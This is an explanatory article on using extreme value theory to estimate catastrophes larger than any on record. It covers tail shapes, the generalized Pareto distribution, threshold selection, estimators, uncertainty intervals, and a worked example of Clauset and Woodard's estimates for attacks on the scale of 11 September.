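# Extreme value theory for estimating catastrophes larger than any on record

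## What it means to estimate an event larger than any on record

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest observations in a record, such as the highest flood or the deadliest epidemic. Hydrologists, seismologists and insurers use it to estimate how likely even larger events are. They fit a curve to the biggest values they have and extend it beyond the largest. Researchers have since done the same with deaths in wars, terrorist attacks and epidemics.

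A simpler way to estimate the chance of an event is to count how often it has happened, but this fails for events larger than any on record. Suppose that ten industrial explosions in some country each killed more than 10 people over twenty years, and the worst killed 50. If five of the ten killed more than 20, a reasonable first guess is that the next explosion on the list has a one-half chance of doing so. For an explosion that kills 500, ten times the worst on the list, the count is zero out of ten. The count is also zero for 51 deaths and for 5 million, so it is useless as an estimate. Every record-breaking event had a count of zero before it happened. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, nearly six times as many as the next largest terrorist event. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2012) removed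 those attacks from the data and still put the chance of at least one attack of that size between 1968 and 2007 at 11 to 35 percent.

An estimate of an event larger than any on record cannot come from the data alone. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026) write in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* that there is no information in regions without data, and that any guarantee about those regions needs an extra assumption. In extreme value theory, that assumption is about the shape of the tail, the part of a distribution that holds its largest values.

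### Tails, thresholds and return periods

The exceedance probability, P(X > x), is the chance that an event is larger than x. Half the events on the planner's list have more than 20 deaths, so P(X > 20) is 0.5. The threshold, u, is the size above which an event belongs to the tail and is included in the fit. Here it is 10 deaths.

The return period is the average time between events of at least a stated size. If ten explosions occur in twenty years and five of them kill more than 20 people, explosions that deadly have a return period of four years. A flood with a return period of 100 years has a 1 percent chance of occurring in any one year and a 26 percent chance of occurring within the next thirty, and two such floods can occur in the same decade. These calculations assume a stationary process, in which neither the rate of events nor the distribution of their sizes changes over time.

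Tails differ in how fast they fall. A bell curve has a thin tail, in which each doubling of the distance from the mean reduces the probability by a far larger factor than the one before. About 1 value in 44 lies more than two standard deviations above the mean, about 1 in 31,600 more than four, and fewer than one in a quadrillion more than eight. Under a power law, P(X > x) is proportional to x to the power −a, so each doubling of size reduces the probability by the same factor. If the tail exponent a is 1, an event larger than 200 is half as likely as one larger than 100, and an event larger than 2 million is half as likely as one larger than 1 million. Statisticians call a tail heavy when it falls more slowly than any exponential curve, as a power law's does. The lognormal, the distribution of a quantity whose logarithm follows a bell curve, also has a heavy tail, although it eventually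 drops below that of every power law.

Human heights vary far less than town sizes. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* compares the extremes of each. The tallest and shortest adult men on record were 272 and 57 centimetres, a ratio of 4.8, while the largest and smallest American municipalities, New York with 8 million people and Duffield, Virginia, with 52, differ by a ratio of at least 150,000. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) calculates that if heights followed a power law with the real average of 1.7 metres, 180 million Americans would stand 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

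### One list and three curves

Say the ten explosions killed 12, 14, 15, 17, 19, 22, 25, 30, 38 and 50 people. The planner can fit a bell curve from the mean and standard deviation of these tolls (24.2 and 12.1), or a lognormal from the mean and standard deviation of their logarithms (3.09 and 0.46). For a power law above u = 10, the standard estimate of a is 1.27, the number of events divided by the sum of ln(x/u).

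| Chance that an explosion kills more than | Counting | Bell curve | Lognormal | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| 35 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 500 | 0 | a decimal point, then over 330 zeros | about 4 in a trillion | about 1 in 150 |

Within the range of the recorded data, the curves are hard to tell apart. The bell curve fits worst, since it puts 12 percent of its probability below 10 deaths and the list excludes explosions that small, but with only ten observations a standard test of normality does not reject it at the 5 percent level. At 500 deaths, the estimates differ greatly. With one explosion every two years, the power law implies a return period of about 290 years for an explosion that kills more than 500 people, while the lognormal implies about 450 billion years, more than thirty times the age of the universe. A planner's choice between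 these two curves might therefore determine whether stronger walls seem worth paying for.

Even a long record may not show which distribution the events follow. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) drew artificial samples from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential, and tested whether a power law could have produced them. With 100 observations or fewer, the test could not on average rule out a power law, even for the lognormal and exponential samples. They then took 24 real data sets, several with many thousands of entries, and could exclude the lognormal for only one, the sizes of web requests. War intensities and deaths in terrorist attacks were compatible with a power law, a lognormal and a stretched exponential, another heavy-tailed curve that falls faster than a power law. Clauset and colleagues argue that the choice between such curves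 still matters, because conclusions about rare large events "can differ enormously even if the forms are indistinguishable" over the range of the data.

### Three notations for the same tail

Published tail estimates are hard to compare because researchers describe the steepness of a power law in different ways. Many report the exponent of the density, the curve that gives the relative frequency of sizes near x, and call it α. The exceedance probability is the area under the density beyond x, and integrating x to the power −α gives x to the power −(α − 1), so the tail exponent a is α − 1. For example, Newman drew a million random numbers from a density with α = 2.5, and their exceedance plot has a slope of 1.5 on logarithmic axes.

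Statisticians who start from extreme value theory usually report the shape parameter ξ of the generalized Pareto distribution (GPD), a two-parameter family of curves for the amounts by which events exceed a high threshold. When ξ is positive the GPD becomes a power law far out in the tail, with exponent 1/ξ. At zero its tail is exponential, and below zero it has an end point beyond which nothing can occur. For heavy tails, then:

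a = α − 1 = 1/ξ

A larger α or a means a thinner tail, while a larger ξ means a heavier one.

Clauset gives α = 1.53 for battle deaths in wars between states. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) gives ξ = 1.50 for deaths in two thousand years of armed conflict. *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) gives a tail exponent of 0.71 for epidemics, printed with a minus sign. The table converts all three to the exponent a and adds Clauset and Woodard's terrorism estimate for contrast. The last column, 10 to the power −a, is the share of events beyond some large size that are also beyond ten times that size.

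| Record | As published | a | ξ | α | Share beyond ten times the size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interstate wars (Clauset) | α = 1.53 | 0.53 | 1.9 | 1.53 | 30% |
| Armed conflicts (Cirillo and Taleb) | ξ = 1.50 | 0.67 | 1.5 | 1.67 | 22% |
| Epidemics (Marani and colleagues) | exponent −0.71 | 0.71 | 1.4 | 1.71 | 19% |
| Terrorist attacks (Clauset and Woodard) | α = 2.4 | 1.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4% |

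On a common scale, wars, conflicts and epidemics have similar tails, and terrorism has a much thinner one. The digits 0.71 appear in both of the last two rows but mean quite different things. The notation also varies between papers. Cirillo and Taleb write α for 1/ξ, Marani and colleagues write α for −1/ξ, and Engelke and colleagues write γ for ξ.

The table compares only how quickly the tails fall, because the sizes are different quantities. Size means battle deaths for interstate wars, deaths of soldiers and civilians combined for armed conflicts, and deaths per year as a fraction of the world's population for epidemics.

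### When the average does not settle

In the first three rows, a is below 1 (equivalently, ξ is above 1), so the power law has an infinite mean. Any actual list of deaths has a finite average, but under such a power law that average tends to keep growing as the list gets longer.

With a = 0.5 and a threshold of 1, one event in a hundred exceeds 10,000 and one in a thousand exceeds 1 million. The largest event in a record of 100 will typically be around 10,000, which adds 100 to the average. In a record of 1,000, the largest will typically be around 1 million, which adds 1,000. The average therefore grows roughly in proportion to the length of the record. Newman concludes that one can quote an average for the sample in hand, but that it is not a reliable guide to the next sample. Between very large events the average drifts downward, which looks like improvement even if the process has not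 changed.

Even if the mean is finite, averaging a short record can underestimate it. The power law for the explosions, with a = 1.27, has a mean of about 46 deaths, nearly twice the 24 that the planner gets by averaging the list, because the curve allows for large explosions that ten draws will usually miss. The standard error on a is about 0.4, so the list is too short to show whether the mean is finite.

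No war can kill more people than are alive, as Cirillo and Taleb point out, so the true mean death toll must be finite even when the fitted curve implies an infinite one. The curve must therefore stop being accurate somewhere below the world's population.

### How often and how large

A tail gives the chance that an event is large once it has happened. The planner also needs to know how many events to expect. The yearly rate of events larger than x is the product of the two:

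rate of events above x = λ × P(X > x)

where λ is the number of events per year above the threshold. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist who turned to the statistics of war, made this split in the 1940s. He treated the outbreaks of wars as a Poisson process, random arrivals at a constant average rate, and their sizes as draws from a power law. In the data that Clauset uses, a new interstate war began every 1.91 years on average. Marani and colleagues build their epidemic estimates from the same two ingredients but let the number of epidemics per year vary over time.

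For the explosions, λ is 0.5 per year, which gives about ten over the next twenty years. Each has about a 1 in 150 chance of killing more than 500 people, so the chance of at least one that deadly is roughly 7 percent. If industry grows and explosions come every year, the chance rises to about 13 percent with the same tail. That increase is small compared with the difference between the lognormal and power-law estimates, but uncertainty about frequency multiplies uncertainty about the tail. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) notes that Clauset and Woodard's forecasts of the chance of another attack on the scale of 11 September in 2012–2021 ranged from 0.04 to 0.94, depending on the tail model and on how many attacks the decade would bring.

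The frequency and size of wars can also change separately. Wars might become rarer while each one remains as likely to grow enormous, or they might stay as common but no longer reach the most extreme sizes. We cannot tell from a fall in total deaths which of these has happened, or whether either has.

Several questions need answers before anyone acts on a figure like 1 in 150. Why should the tails of floods, wars and epidemics follow one family of curves, and when do they not? How much do errors in the exponent and the choice of threshold affect the estimate? What happens to an infinite mean once the world's population limits the number of deaths? Can two centuries of wars show whether large ones have become less likely? Floods, heatwaves and earthquakes have sometimes exceeded their old records, so earlier extrapolations can be checked against them. The hardest question is whether a curve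 fitted to events that killed thousands or millions can support a probability for one that kills most of humanity, or for a kind of catastrophe that has never happened.

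## The theorem that permits extrapolation, and what it assumes

The planner's only reason to prefer a power law for the ten explosions was that it fit tolerably well. Two theorems narrow the choice. Under conditions that most textbook distributions meet, the amounts by which events exceed a high threshold approximately follow a GPD, whatever curve describes the smaller events. The planner can then set the small explosions aside and estimate the GPD's two parameters from the large ones. This closely parallels the central limit theorem, under which sums of many independent quantities tend towards a bell curve even if the quantities themselves follow some other curve.

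### Maxima and excesses

Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett found the possible limits for maxima in 1928, and Boris Gnedenko gave a general proof in 1943. Divide a record into blocks of n observations, such as years of daily rainfall, and keep the largest value M of each block. Larger blocks have larger maxima, so subtract a location b and divide by a scale c, both of which depend on n. If the rescaled maximum settles on a distribution as n grows, and that distribution is not a single point, then for suitable b and c it must be

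P((M − b)/c ≤ x) → exp(−(1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ))

for some value of ξ. Statisticians call this the generalized extreme value distribution.

Keeping one value per block wastes data, since the second-largest flood of one year may exceed the largest of another. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, date the turn towards threshold exceedances to the early 1970s. August Balkema and Laurens de Haan in 1974, and James Pickands in 1975, proved the result that supports it. Let y be the excess of an event over the threshold u. As u rises towards the largest possible value,

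P(X − u > y, given that X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

with an error that shrinks to zero. This is the GPD. Its scale parameter σ sets the typical size of an excess. At ξ = 0 the right-hand side becomes e^(−y/σ), and wherever the bracket is negative the probability is zero.

The two formulas have the same ξ. If λ events a year exceed u, at random times, the chance that a year has none above u + y is exp(−λ(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)). This is the curve for maxima, with a different location and scale.

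| ξ | Tail | Example | Chance that an excess is larger than 10σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | ends at u + σ | uniform: a random point on a ruler | 0 |
| 0 | exponential | the wait until an atom decays | 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.5 | power law, a = 2 | Pareto with a finite mean | 1 in 36 |
| 1.5 | power law, a = 0.67 | Pareto with an infinite mean | 1 in 6 |

The class of distributions with a limit of ξ = 0 is very broad. It includes the bell curve and the lognormal, whose estimates for an explosion with more than 500 deaths differed by over 300 orders of magnitude. So even if we know that the limit is ξ = 0, we still know little about the chance of a particular large event.

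### Why so few curves are possible

For two distributions the result is exact and takes one line to prove. An exponential variable has P(X > x) = e^(−x/σ). Given that it has passed u, the chance that it also passes u + y is

e^(−(u + y)/σ) / e^(−u/σ) = e^(−y/σ)

and u cancels. An atom that has lasted an hour has the same distribution of remaining time as a new one.

A Pareto variable is a pure power law, with P(X > x) proportional to x^(−a). The same division gives

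((u + y)/u)^(−a) = (1 + y/u)^(−a)

which is the GPD with ξ = 1/a and σ = u/a. Here u does not cancel, and excesses grow in proportion to the threshold. With the planner's a = 1.27, half of the explosions that pass 10 deaths go on to pass 17, and half of those that pass 500 go on to pass about 860.

Both cases show threshold stability. If excesses over u follow a GPD, so do excesses over any higher threshold v, with the same ξ and a new scale

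σ_v = σ_u + ξ(v − u)

For the explosions, σ rises from about 8 at a threshold of 10 to about 390 at a threshold of 500, while ξ stays at 0.79. This property also explains why the GPD family is so small. If the distribution of excesses approaches a limiting curve as the threshold rises, raising the threshold further can change only the curve's scale, and GPDs are the only continuous curves that behave this way.

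Extrapolation rests on the same property. The statistician estimates ξ where there are data and carries it unchanged to thresholds where there are none.

### The conditions

Both theorems, in their basic form, treat observations as independent draws from one distribution. Rainfall in Padua does not fully meet this assumption. Belzile and Davison used only July to September data from 1878 to 2016, because summer and winter rain differ, but still found that the level exceeded on the wettest tenth of rainy days had risen by about 3.4 millimetres since 1950. They judged the rise small enough to ignore for comparing methods.

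The error can be much larger when there are two kinds of event. Suppose 999 accidents in 1,000 have exponentially distributed tolls with a mean of 10 deaths, and the remaining one follows a power law above 10 deaths with a = 1. The power law determines the limit because its tail shrinks more slowly than the exponential's. But a record of 300 accidents has a 74 percent chance of containing none of the rare kind. An exponential curve fitted to such a record would put the chance of more than 1,000 deaths in an accident at less than one in a trillion trillion trillion, when the true chance is 1 in 100,000. Improving the fit would not correct this error, because the record contains no data on the rare kind.

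The theorems still hold when observations close together in time are dependent, provided that extremes far apart are nearly independent. A three-day storm, for example, produces a cluster of three high daily totals. These carry less information than totals from three separate storms, so early analysts kept only the peak of each cluster. Cirillo and Taleb follow historians in counting the Battle of France and the attack on Pearl Harbor as parts of one war, because the two were not independent. They also warn that a label such as "Mongolian Invasions" combines campaigns that may not have formed a single event, and so can create an event larger than any that took place.

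The threshold must also be high enough for the approximation to hold, because a lower one lets ordinary events influence the estimate of ξ. If the threshold is too high, though, too few events remain for estimation. Belzile and Davison review more than 40 procedures for choosing a threshold that balances the two problems, and suggest keeping at least 20 exceedances whatever the size of the record.

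Finally, the tail must be regular enough to have a limit. Consider a game that pays 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. A prize above 4 is certain to be above 6, since the next prize is 8. A prize above 6 has only a one-half chance of being above 9. The same pattern recurs at 8 and 12 and at every later doubling, so the distribution of excesses never settles on one curve as the threshold rises. Other tails fall too slowly. *Increased extinction probability of the Madden-Julian Oscillation after about 27 days* (2023), a study of a tropical weather pattern, derives one that falls more slowly than any power law and would need an infinite ξ.

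Engelke and colleagues note that a large majority of well-known distributions have a limit, but nobody knows whether wars or epidemics follow a well-known distribution beyond the largest on record. The data can also be misleading about the correct class. War deaths have a ceiling, which in theory puts them in the class with ξ below zero. But Cirillo and Taleb note that the ceiling is too far above the death tolls of most wars to show in the data, which look as if ξ were positive.

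### Slow convergence

The theorems describe the limit as the threshold rises. At a threshold used in practice, the best value of ξ can differ from the limiting one. *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* (Belzile and Davison, 2020) gives a formula for the difference, based on r(x), the exceedance probability divided by the density. At threshold u, a GPD with scale r(u) and shape r′(u), the slope of r at u, usually approximates the excesses better than one with the limiting shape. For a pure power law with tail exponent a, r(x) is x/a, whose slope is 1/a everywhere, so the approximation is exact at any threshold.

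For a lognormal the slope keeps changing. If the median is 1 and the logarithm has a standard deviation of 1, the formula gives ξ = 0.25 at the level that 1 percent of events exceed (about 10.2), 0.16 at the level that one in a million exceed, and 0.12 at the level that one in a trillion exceed. In the limit, ξ is zero. A statistician who fits the top 1 percent would therefore mistake the lognormal for a power law with a tail exponent of about 4.

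The next table compares three tails beyond the 1 percent level: the true lognormal, a GPD with the scale and shape that the formula gives at that level, and an exponential with the same scale. The largest event in a record of 10,000 would typically be around 41.

| Chance of an event larger than | True lognormal | GPD, ξ = 0.25 | Exponential, ξ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.37 in a thousand | 1.39 in a thousand | 0.79 in a thousand |
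| 100 | 2.1 in a million | 4.4 in a million | 0.7 in a trillion |
| 1,000 | 2.5 in a trillion | 495 in a trillion | a decimal point, then over 110 zeros |

At 20, which is within the record, the GPD's estimate of the probability is almost exactly right. At 100 the estimate is too high by a factor of two, and at 1,000 by a factor of 200. These are not sampling errors, because the calculation uses the exact lognormal. Setting ξ to its theoretically correct limit of 0 does far worse, underestimating the probability at 100 by a factor of about 3 million.

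Other distributions converge just as slowly. Fisher and Tippett warned in 1928 that maxima from a normal distribution approach their limit "with extreme slowness" (quoted in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, 2020). *Penultimate Analysis of the Conditional Multivariate Extremes Tail Model* (2019) gives the error as roughly proportional to 1/log n, so halving it requires squaring the number of observations, for example from a thousand to a million. In their 2026 review, Belzile and Davison fitted GPDs to ten million simulated exceedances from a normal distribution. Even with the threshold at the 1 percent level, the fitted ξ was −0.088, which implies a finite upper limit that the normal distribution does not have. The fits still stayed close to the true tail down to probabilities of about 1 in 10,000.

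For a stretched exponential, the error is in the other direction. If P(X > x) is exp(−x^0.3), the formula gives ξ = 0.51 at the 1 percent level, although the limit is again zero. This matters for wars and terrorist attacks, because Clauset and colleagues could not rule out a lognormal or a stretched exponential for either. A positive ξ estimated from such records may describe the observed range well and still be badly wrong for events a hundred times larger.

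*The PORTSEA (Portuguese School of Extremes and Applications)* (2024) notes that extreme value theory also has no general rule for how slow the approach will be, because the rate depends strongly on the tail. The central limit theorem has such a rule, the Berry–Esseen theorem, under which the error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n in broad conditions.

### What the k largest observations can guarantee

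Buriticá and Engelke (2024), in *Progression*, show that for tails without an end point, the basic theorem justifies extrapolating to events rarer than those at the threshold by any fixed factor. For a factor of 1,000, the ratio of estimated to true exceedance probability tends to 1 over that whole range as the threshold rises. The result does not bound the error at any given threshold. Extrapolating further requires a second-order condition, which specifies how fast the excesses approach the GPD. According to Belzile and Davison's 2026 review, the functions in such conditions are so hard to estimate that analysts apparently cannot use them with real data.

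The number of large observations sets another limit. Say k events in a record exceed u, and a larger size x is so rare that a record of that length would contain m such events on average, with m below 1. Under a power law,

x = u × (k/m)^ξ

Even with a perfect power law, the usual estimate of ξ has a standard error of ξ/√k, so the error in the logarithm of x is about ξ × ln(k/m)/√k. For ξ = 1 and an event expected once in a thousand such records (m = 0.001), an error of one standard error multiplies or divides the estimated size by about 3 with 100 exceedances and by nearly 8 with 25. *Extreme quantile regression in a proportional tail framework* (2020) requires the logarithm of m to be small compared with √k. Otherwise the estimate may not converge on the truth even as the record grows. *A Location-Invariant Estimator of Extremal Quantile Treatment Effects for Heavy-Tailed Distributions*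 (2026) also finds that extrapolation becomes unstable with too few extreme observations, and calls this "an inherent applicability boundary".

Most guarantees hold only in the limit where the sample size n and the number of extreme observations used, k, both grow to infinity while k/n falls to zero. *Accurate Bayesian inference for tail risk extrapolation in time series* (2025) shows that, for dependent data, its intervals for the shape and scale reach their stated coverage in this limit. In their 2026 survey, Engelke and colleagues also describe guarantees for finite samples, which scale with k rather than n. Adding thousands of small events to a record therefore does little to improve the estimate of its tail.

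Lederer, Sabourin and Taheri (2025), in *Adaptive tail index estimation*, derive a finite-sample error bound for estimating ξ that holds for every tail that approaches a power law. They assume n independent observations, divide each of the k largest by the (k + 1)th largest, and estimate ξ as the average logarithm of these ratios. As k grows, the sampling error shrinks, but the bias grows because the estimate includes less extreme events. Up to some k*, the bias is no larger than the bound on the sampling error, so twice that bound covers both. At 95 percent confidence, their formula puts the estimate within about 77 percent of the true ξ for k = 100, and within about 20 percent for k = 1,000.

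These figures apply only if k is no larger than k*, which depends on the unknown tail. Lederer and colleagues conjecture that no universal method can find a lower limit for k* without further assumptions. Their rule for choosing k from the data performs nearly as well as k*, but this is guaranteed only once the sample reaches a minimum size that also depends on the tail. Someone with a short record of wars therefore cannot tell from that record whether the guarantee applies.

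## Fitting a tail and computing the chance of a new record

To estimate the chance of a record-breaking event, an analyst first chooses a threshold, then estimates the tail's parameters from the events above it. The analyst then tests the fitted curve, compares it with alternative curves, and multiplies the resulting exceedance probability by the rate of events. The planner's ten explosions are few enough to work through each formula by hand. Clauset and Woodard's study of terrorism applies most of these steps to nearly a thousand large attacks.

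### Choosing the threshold

One traditional tool is the mean-excess plot. For each candidate threshold u it shows the average amount by which the events above u exceed it:

e(u) = Σ(x − u) / (number of events above u)

If the excesses over some threshold u₀ follow a GPD with ξ below 1, then at every higher threshold

e(u) = (σ + ξ(u − u₀)) / (1 − ξ)

which is a straight line with slope ξ/(1 − ξ). The analyst takes the lowest threshold above which the plot looks straight. A level line points to an exponential tail and a rising one to a heavy tail. For the ten explosions, the mean excess is 14.2 deaths at a threshold of 10, 13 at 20 and 14 at 30. Under the planner's power law it would rise from about 37 to about 110. The plot is no help when ξ is 1 or more, because the true mean excess is then infinite, and the tails fitted to wars and epidemics are in that range.

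A stability plot works for any ξ. The analyst fits the tail at many thresholds and plots the estimates of ξ and σ − ξu. Both should stay constant once the threshold is high enough. For a pure power law, the analyst can plot the tail exponent a instead. The planner's estimate of a is 1.27 at a threshold of 10, 2.19 at 20 and 2.68 at 30, so it has not leveled off. Raising the threshold from 10 to 20 lowers the estimated chance that an explosion kills more than 500 people from 1 in 150 to 1 in 2,300.

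Two people can read the same plot differently, so Clauset and colleagues recommend an automatic rule. For each candidate u, fit a power law to the events above it and compute the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance

D = max |S(x) − F(x)|

where S(x) is the share of those events no larger than x, and F(x) is the share that the fitted curve predicts. Then choose the u with the smallest D. D tends to be large both when u is so low that ordinary events distort the fit and when it is so high that few events remain. Maximum likelihood cannot make this choice, as Gillespie (2017), in *Estimating the Number of Casualties in the American Indian War*, explains, because each threshold gives a different data set and their likelihoods are not comparable.

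In simulations, Clauset and colleagues found that the rule located the true threshold well when the tail held about 1,000 observations or more, and that a threshold somewhat too high does less harm than one too low. The rule is weaker for studying record events, because S(x) and F(x) are both close to 1 far out in the tail, so a poor fit to the very largest events barely changes D.

### Estimating the shape

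With the threshold fixed and n events above it, write y for each excess x − u. Maximum likelihood picks the ξ and σ that make the observed excesses most probable, by maximising

ℓ(ξ, σ) = −n ln σ − (1 + 1/ξ) Σ ln(1 + ξy/σ)

A computer does this numerically, usually with ξ restricted to values above −1, since below that the formula has no maximum.

The Hill estimator assumes a pure power law above u, and needs only an average:

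ξ = (1/n) Σ ln(x/u)

The inverse of the Hill estimator is the planner's estimate of a. Every term in the estimator's sum is positive, so it always returns a heavy tail, even for data from a bell curve.

The Pickands estimator uses the spacing of three large observations. If x₍ₖ₎ is the kth largest event,

ξ = ln[(x₍ₖ₎ − x₍₂ₖ₎) / (x₍₂ₖ₎ − x₍₄ₖ₎)] / ln 2

It can return a ξ of either sign, and adding a constant to every observation does not change the estimate. But it uses only a small part of the data, so its estimates vary a lot from sample to sample.

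For the ten explosions, the Hill estimator gives ξ of about 0.8. The Pickands estimator gives 0.38 with k = 2 and −0.12 with k = 1. Maximum likelihood for the GPD gives −0.36, which implies that no explosion can kill more than about 64 people. The estimates differ mainly because ten events are too few. Clauset and colleagues suggest at least 50 for a reliable exponent. With many events from a true power law, all of these estimates would converge, but the GPD estimate would converge more slowly than Hill's. Because the GPD assumes less about the form of the tail, its standard error for ξ is larger, about (1 + ξ)/√n against ξ/√n for Hill. At ξ = 0.7 it is 2.4 times as large.

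Many older studies estimated the tail exponent by drawing a histogram on logarithmic axes and taking the slope of a straight line through it. Clauset and colleagues tested this method on 10,000 artificial whole numbers with a true tail exponent of 1.5. It gave an estimate of 0.5, with an error bar of 0.1 that was too small to reveal the mistake. Maximum likelihood gave 1.49.

### Testing the fit and its rivals

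An analyst can fit a power law to any list of numbers, so the next step is to check whether it fits well. Clauset and colleagues compute D for the real data, then generate thousands of artificial data sets from the fitted curve. They refit the curve to each artificial set, including the threshold, before computing its D, because the D for the real data was also measured from a curve fitted to those data. The p-value is the share of artificial data sets that fit worse than the real one, and they reject the power law if p is 0.1 or less. About 2,500 artificial sets give p to within 0.01.

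The planner's power law has D = 0.25. More than one in five lists of ten drawn from a true power law, and refitted with the threshold held at 10, have a D at least that large, so the test does not reject the power law. A GPD with an end point at 64 deaths passes the test just as easily.

The remaining check compares the power law with other heavy-tailed curves. Above the threshold, their exceedance probabilities are

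lognormal: Φ((m − ln x)/s) / Φ((m − ln u)/s)

stretched exponential: exp(−λ(x^β − u^β)), with β below 1

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the underlying bell curve of logarithms, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. The likelihood-ratio test adds up, over the events in the tail, the logarithm of how much more probable each event is under one density than under the other:

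R = Σ ln(f₁(x)/f₂(x))

A positive R favours f₁. Dividing R by the product of √n and the standard deviation of its n terms tests whether chance could have produced it. If the result lies between about −1.6 and 1.6, the data do not favour either curve at the 10 percent level. In simulations with power-law and lognormal data, this test reduced wrong choices to a few per thousand because it left doubtful cases undecided.

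A close visual fit cannot replace such a test. *Pattern Analysis of World Conflicts over the past 600 years* (Martelloni, Di Patti and Bardi, 2018) fitted yearly war deaths with a lognormal over the whole range and a power law over the middle of it, and both fits had an R² above 0.999.

### From the tail to a chance of a new record

If λ events a year exceed u, the chance of at least one event larger than x within T years is

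1 − exp(−λT × P(X > x, given X > u))

The last factor is the GPD formula with y = x − u, or (x/u)^(−a) for a pure power law. In a past record, λT is the number of events above the threshold.

The error in this estimate grows with the distance between x and u. The logarithm of the power-law probability is −a × ln(x/u), so an error in a is multiplied by ln(x/u). Since the standard error of a is about a/√n,

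standard error of ln P = a × ln(x/u) / √n

The table gives the factor by which one standard error multiplies or divides the probability when a is 1.

| Target size ÷ threshold | n = 25 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 16 | 4.0 | 1.5 |

These errors cover only chance variation in the sample, and they hold only if the power law continues all the way to x. They look modest even for an event a million times larger than the threshold. For the explosions the factor is 4.8, so the estimate of 1 in 150 could be as low as 1 in 700 or as high as 1 in 30.

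### Intervals, and what a best estimate leaves out

To compute a bootstrap interval, the analyst resamples the record, drawing n events at random and putting each back before the next draw, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. Fitting the tail to this sample gives one estimate of the probability. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 90 percent of the estimates form a 90 percent interval. If the analyst also chooses the threshold anew in each repetition, the interval includes uncertainty about where the tail begins.

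To find a profile-likelihood interval for a quantity such as P(X > 500), the analyst fixes that probability at each possible value and chooses the remaining parameters to maximize the likelihood. The 95 percent interval contains every value whose maximized log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the overall maximum. The interval can be asymmetrical, which suits a probability that cannot fall below zero but might be much higher than the best estimate. For the ten explosions, with a GPD fitted above 10 deaths, it runs from zero to about 1 in 120.

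Bayesian methods begin with a prior, a distribution that expresses what the analyst believes about the parameters before seeing the data. Multiplying it by the likelihood gives the posterior, and averaging P(X > x) over the posterior gives a single probability that already allows for uncertainty in the parameters. For a pure power law with a prior proportional to 1/a, the average has a simple form:

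P(X > x, given X > u) = (1 + ln(x/u)/L)^(−n), where L = Σ ln(x/u) over the events in the record

For the explosions this is 1 in 57, more than twice the 1 in 150 obtained from the best estimate of a. Both figures use the same data and curve, but they differ because an exponent below the best estimate raises the probability by more than an exponent equally far above it lowers the probability. If the power law is right, a planner who uses only the best estimate will therefore tend to understate the risk.

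Bayesian models can also account for flaws in the record. Gillespie applied one to battles and skirmishes between American forces and Native Americans from 1776 to 1890. The Native American records list 126 fights with five casualties but only 69 with four and 51 with six, which suggests that people rounded to the nearest five. Small fights were also more likely to go unrecorded. Gillespie gave each flaw its own parameter and fitted these parameters together with the power law. A standard bootstrap of the recorded tolls would not model either flaw.

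Cui, Rohe and Zhang tested how often Clauset and Woodard's 90 percent bootstrap intervals contain the true probability of a catastrophic event. They simulated 1,000 data sets from each of three distributions and fitted each set with the threshold either given or estimated. In four of the six combinations, the intervals contained the true probability about 90 percent of the time. They contained it only 64 percent of the time for a mixture of real small attacks and a power-law tail with the threshold given. For a generalized Pareto distribution with the threshold estimated, they contained it 71 percent of the time, because the algorithm tended to set the threshold too low and estimate too heavy a tail.

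### Attacks the size of 11 September 2001

Clauset and Woodard used the RAND-MIPT database, which lists 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007. They asked how likely such a record was to contain at least one attack with 2,749 or more deaths, the New York City toll of the September 11 attack. With that attack removed, the largest one left was the August 2007 truck bombing at Sinjar, Iraq, which killed about 500 people.

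The Kolmogorov–Smirnov rule put the threshold at 10 deaths, which left 994 attacks in the tail. The estimate of a was 1.4, and the power law passed the goodness-of-fit test with p = 0.40. R was −0.28 against the lognormal and 0.77 against the stretched exponential, both well within the range expected by chance.

In a short version of the calculation, an attack in the tail has a (2,749/10)^(−1.4) chance, or about 1 in 2,600, of reaching the target size. With 994 such attacks, the expected number is 0.38, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.38), or 32 percent. Starting the power law at one death instead of 10 lowers that chance to 18 percent, because a curve that steep predicts that 4.0 percent of deadly attacks kill at least 10 people, when 7.5 percent actually did.

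For their main estimates, they drew 10,000 bootstrap samples, fitted a tail to each, and averaged 1 − F(2,749)^(N + 1) over the samples. N is the number of attacks above the threshold in a sample, and the added 1 accounts for the attack they had removed. When the threshold could vary, it was 9 or 10 deaths in 48 percent of the fits, but in 15 percent it was 4 or 5, and those fits had much heavier tails, with a around 1.2.

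The *Annals of Applied Statistics* printed the paper with six comments, all titled *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*. One fitted a GPD to the same database at three thresholds, again excluding the 11 September attacks. The table shows its results beside Clauset and Woodard's.

| Tail model | Threshold (deaths) | Estimated chance | 90% interval for Clauset and Woodard's models; published interval for the GPD |
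|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 10 | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law | chosen anew in each sample | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential | 10 | 19% | 12–27% |
| Lognormal | 10 | 11% | 6–17% |
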